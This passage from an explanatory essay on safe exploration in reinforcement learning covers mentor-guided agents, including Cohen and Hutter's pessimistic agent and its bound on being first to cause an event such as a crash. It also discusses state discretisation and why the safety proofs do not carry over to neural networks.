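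Mentee's guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's present position. If Mentee has wrecked the car, the mentor could not drive it either, so the two perform equally well. Kosoy's measure of regret starts at the first step, so it counts the full loss from a trap. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee explores safely, but acknowledge that it could still destroy itself by acting on a wrong prediction.

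*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that weakness. Its agent considers a set of possible environments, adding them from most to least probable until they account for more than a share β of its total belief. If β is 0.95, the environments it ignores hold at most 5 per cent of that belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. It asks the mentor when, under a randomly chosen guess about the environment and the mentor, the mentor would get clearly more reward, or when the worst-case result is zero whatever the agent does.

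As with Mentee, requests for help fade out and the agent ends up doing at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event, such as a crash. The designer doesn't have to define the event or even think of it.

For every event, the proof constructs a hypothetical environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. If the event is a crash, both environments fit the data equally well until a crash happens, so the agent cannot rule out the hypothetical one. If β is high enough, the agent's set of environments always includes it, and the worst-case value of crashing is zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor.

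The probability that the agent is the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability the agent gives the twin at the start. Suppose w is one in a billion. To keep the risk below 1 per cent, β has to be at least 99.999999999 per cent, and an agent that takes such remote possibilities seriously may ask for help for a very long time. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first. Those observations eliminate many wrong environments, so the real one and its twin both become more probable. If w rises to one in 2,000 in this way, a β of 99.9995 per cent is enough.

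A pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor by repeating the best of what the mentor has already done. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Similarly, if a mentor sometimes stops the car 12 metres from the wall and sometimes 5, the agent can learn to stop at 5 metres every time. But stopping at 3 metres would be a new event, and the theorem prevents new events whether they are harmful or beneficial. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore probably never try it, although it is harmless and gives more reward.

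### What the guarantees take for granted

All these results depend on a mentor that stays out of traps, though a fallible mentor can still help a great deal. If the person in the corridor opens the wrong door once in 100 times, the learner's risk is 1 per cent instead of 50. A mistake that happens to do no harm is a worse problem. For example, the mentor might once take an action with a 1 per cent chance of a crash, without crashing. Kosoy's learner considers an action safe if the advisor might take it, so it could repeat this one a thousand times, almost certainly causing a crash. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers the first occurrence of an event, so it gives no further protection against crashes as such once the mentor has crashed the car.

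The mentor in these schemes demonstrates actions and does not have to recognise danger in someone else's plan. Cohen and colleagues agree that it is better to let a person block risky actions, as Saunders and colleagues did, if that person can reliably spot them, because this interferes less with the agent. But they argue that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it. Demonstrating actions would then be safer than approving them. The drawback is that the learner has to judge for itself when to ask the mentor, whereas a backup controller can act even if the learner sees no reason for concern.

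To ask less often, a learner also has to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. A simple way is to divide the states into cells, ask the mentor on the first visit to each cell, and copy that answer on later visits. The learner then never asks more questions than there are cells, however long it runs. For the car, cells of 1 metre by 1 m/s cover distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s with at most 3,000 questions.

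The copied answers are safe only if the cells are small enough. Suppose the learner groups all distances from 45 to 55 metres into one cell. It sees the mentor hold its speed of 20 m/s for half a second at 54 metres, which leaves 44 metres to stop in. The learner copies this at 46 metres, which leaves 36, and crashes because the car needs 40. It cannot find the right cell size by experiment, because it would learn that a cell is too large only by crashing. Someone must therefore know in advance how similar two states have to be for the same action to be safe in both. Smaller cells also mean more questions, and a robot with a dozen state variables would need an enormous number of them.

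Neural networks avoid this explosion by generalising from one state to another, but they learn from data which states to treat as alike, with no guarantee that the result is safe. The proofs rely on conditions that such networks do not meet. Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm and Kosoy's keep separate records or calculations for a finite number of states. Cohen and Hutter's agent must give some probability to the true environment and update its beliefs exactly, which can be computed only for very simple sets of environments. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) examines whether conservative exploration can work without a model of the environment, which would bring it closer to the actor-critic methods used on robots.

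A designer could imitate Cohen and Hutter's pessimism by training five networks and planning for the worst of their predictions. But all five can be confidently wrong in the same way, as can the heads of a student that asks for advice when uncertain, and then even the worst prediction includes no crash. Cohen and Hutter's agent would still consider a crash, because its set of environments includes one in which the first crash ends all reward. A designer would have to add that possibility to the five networks if they were all trained on the same data.
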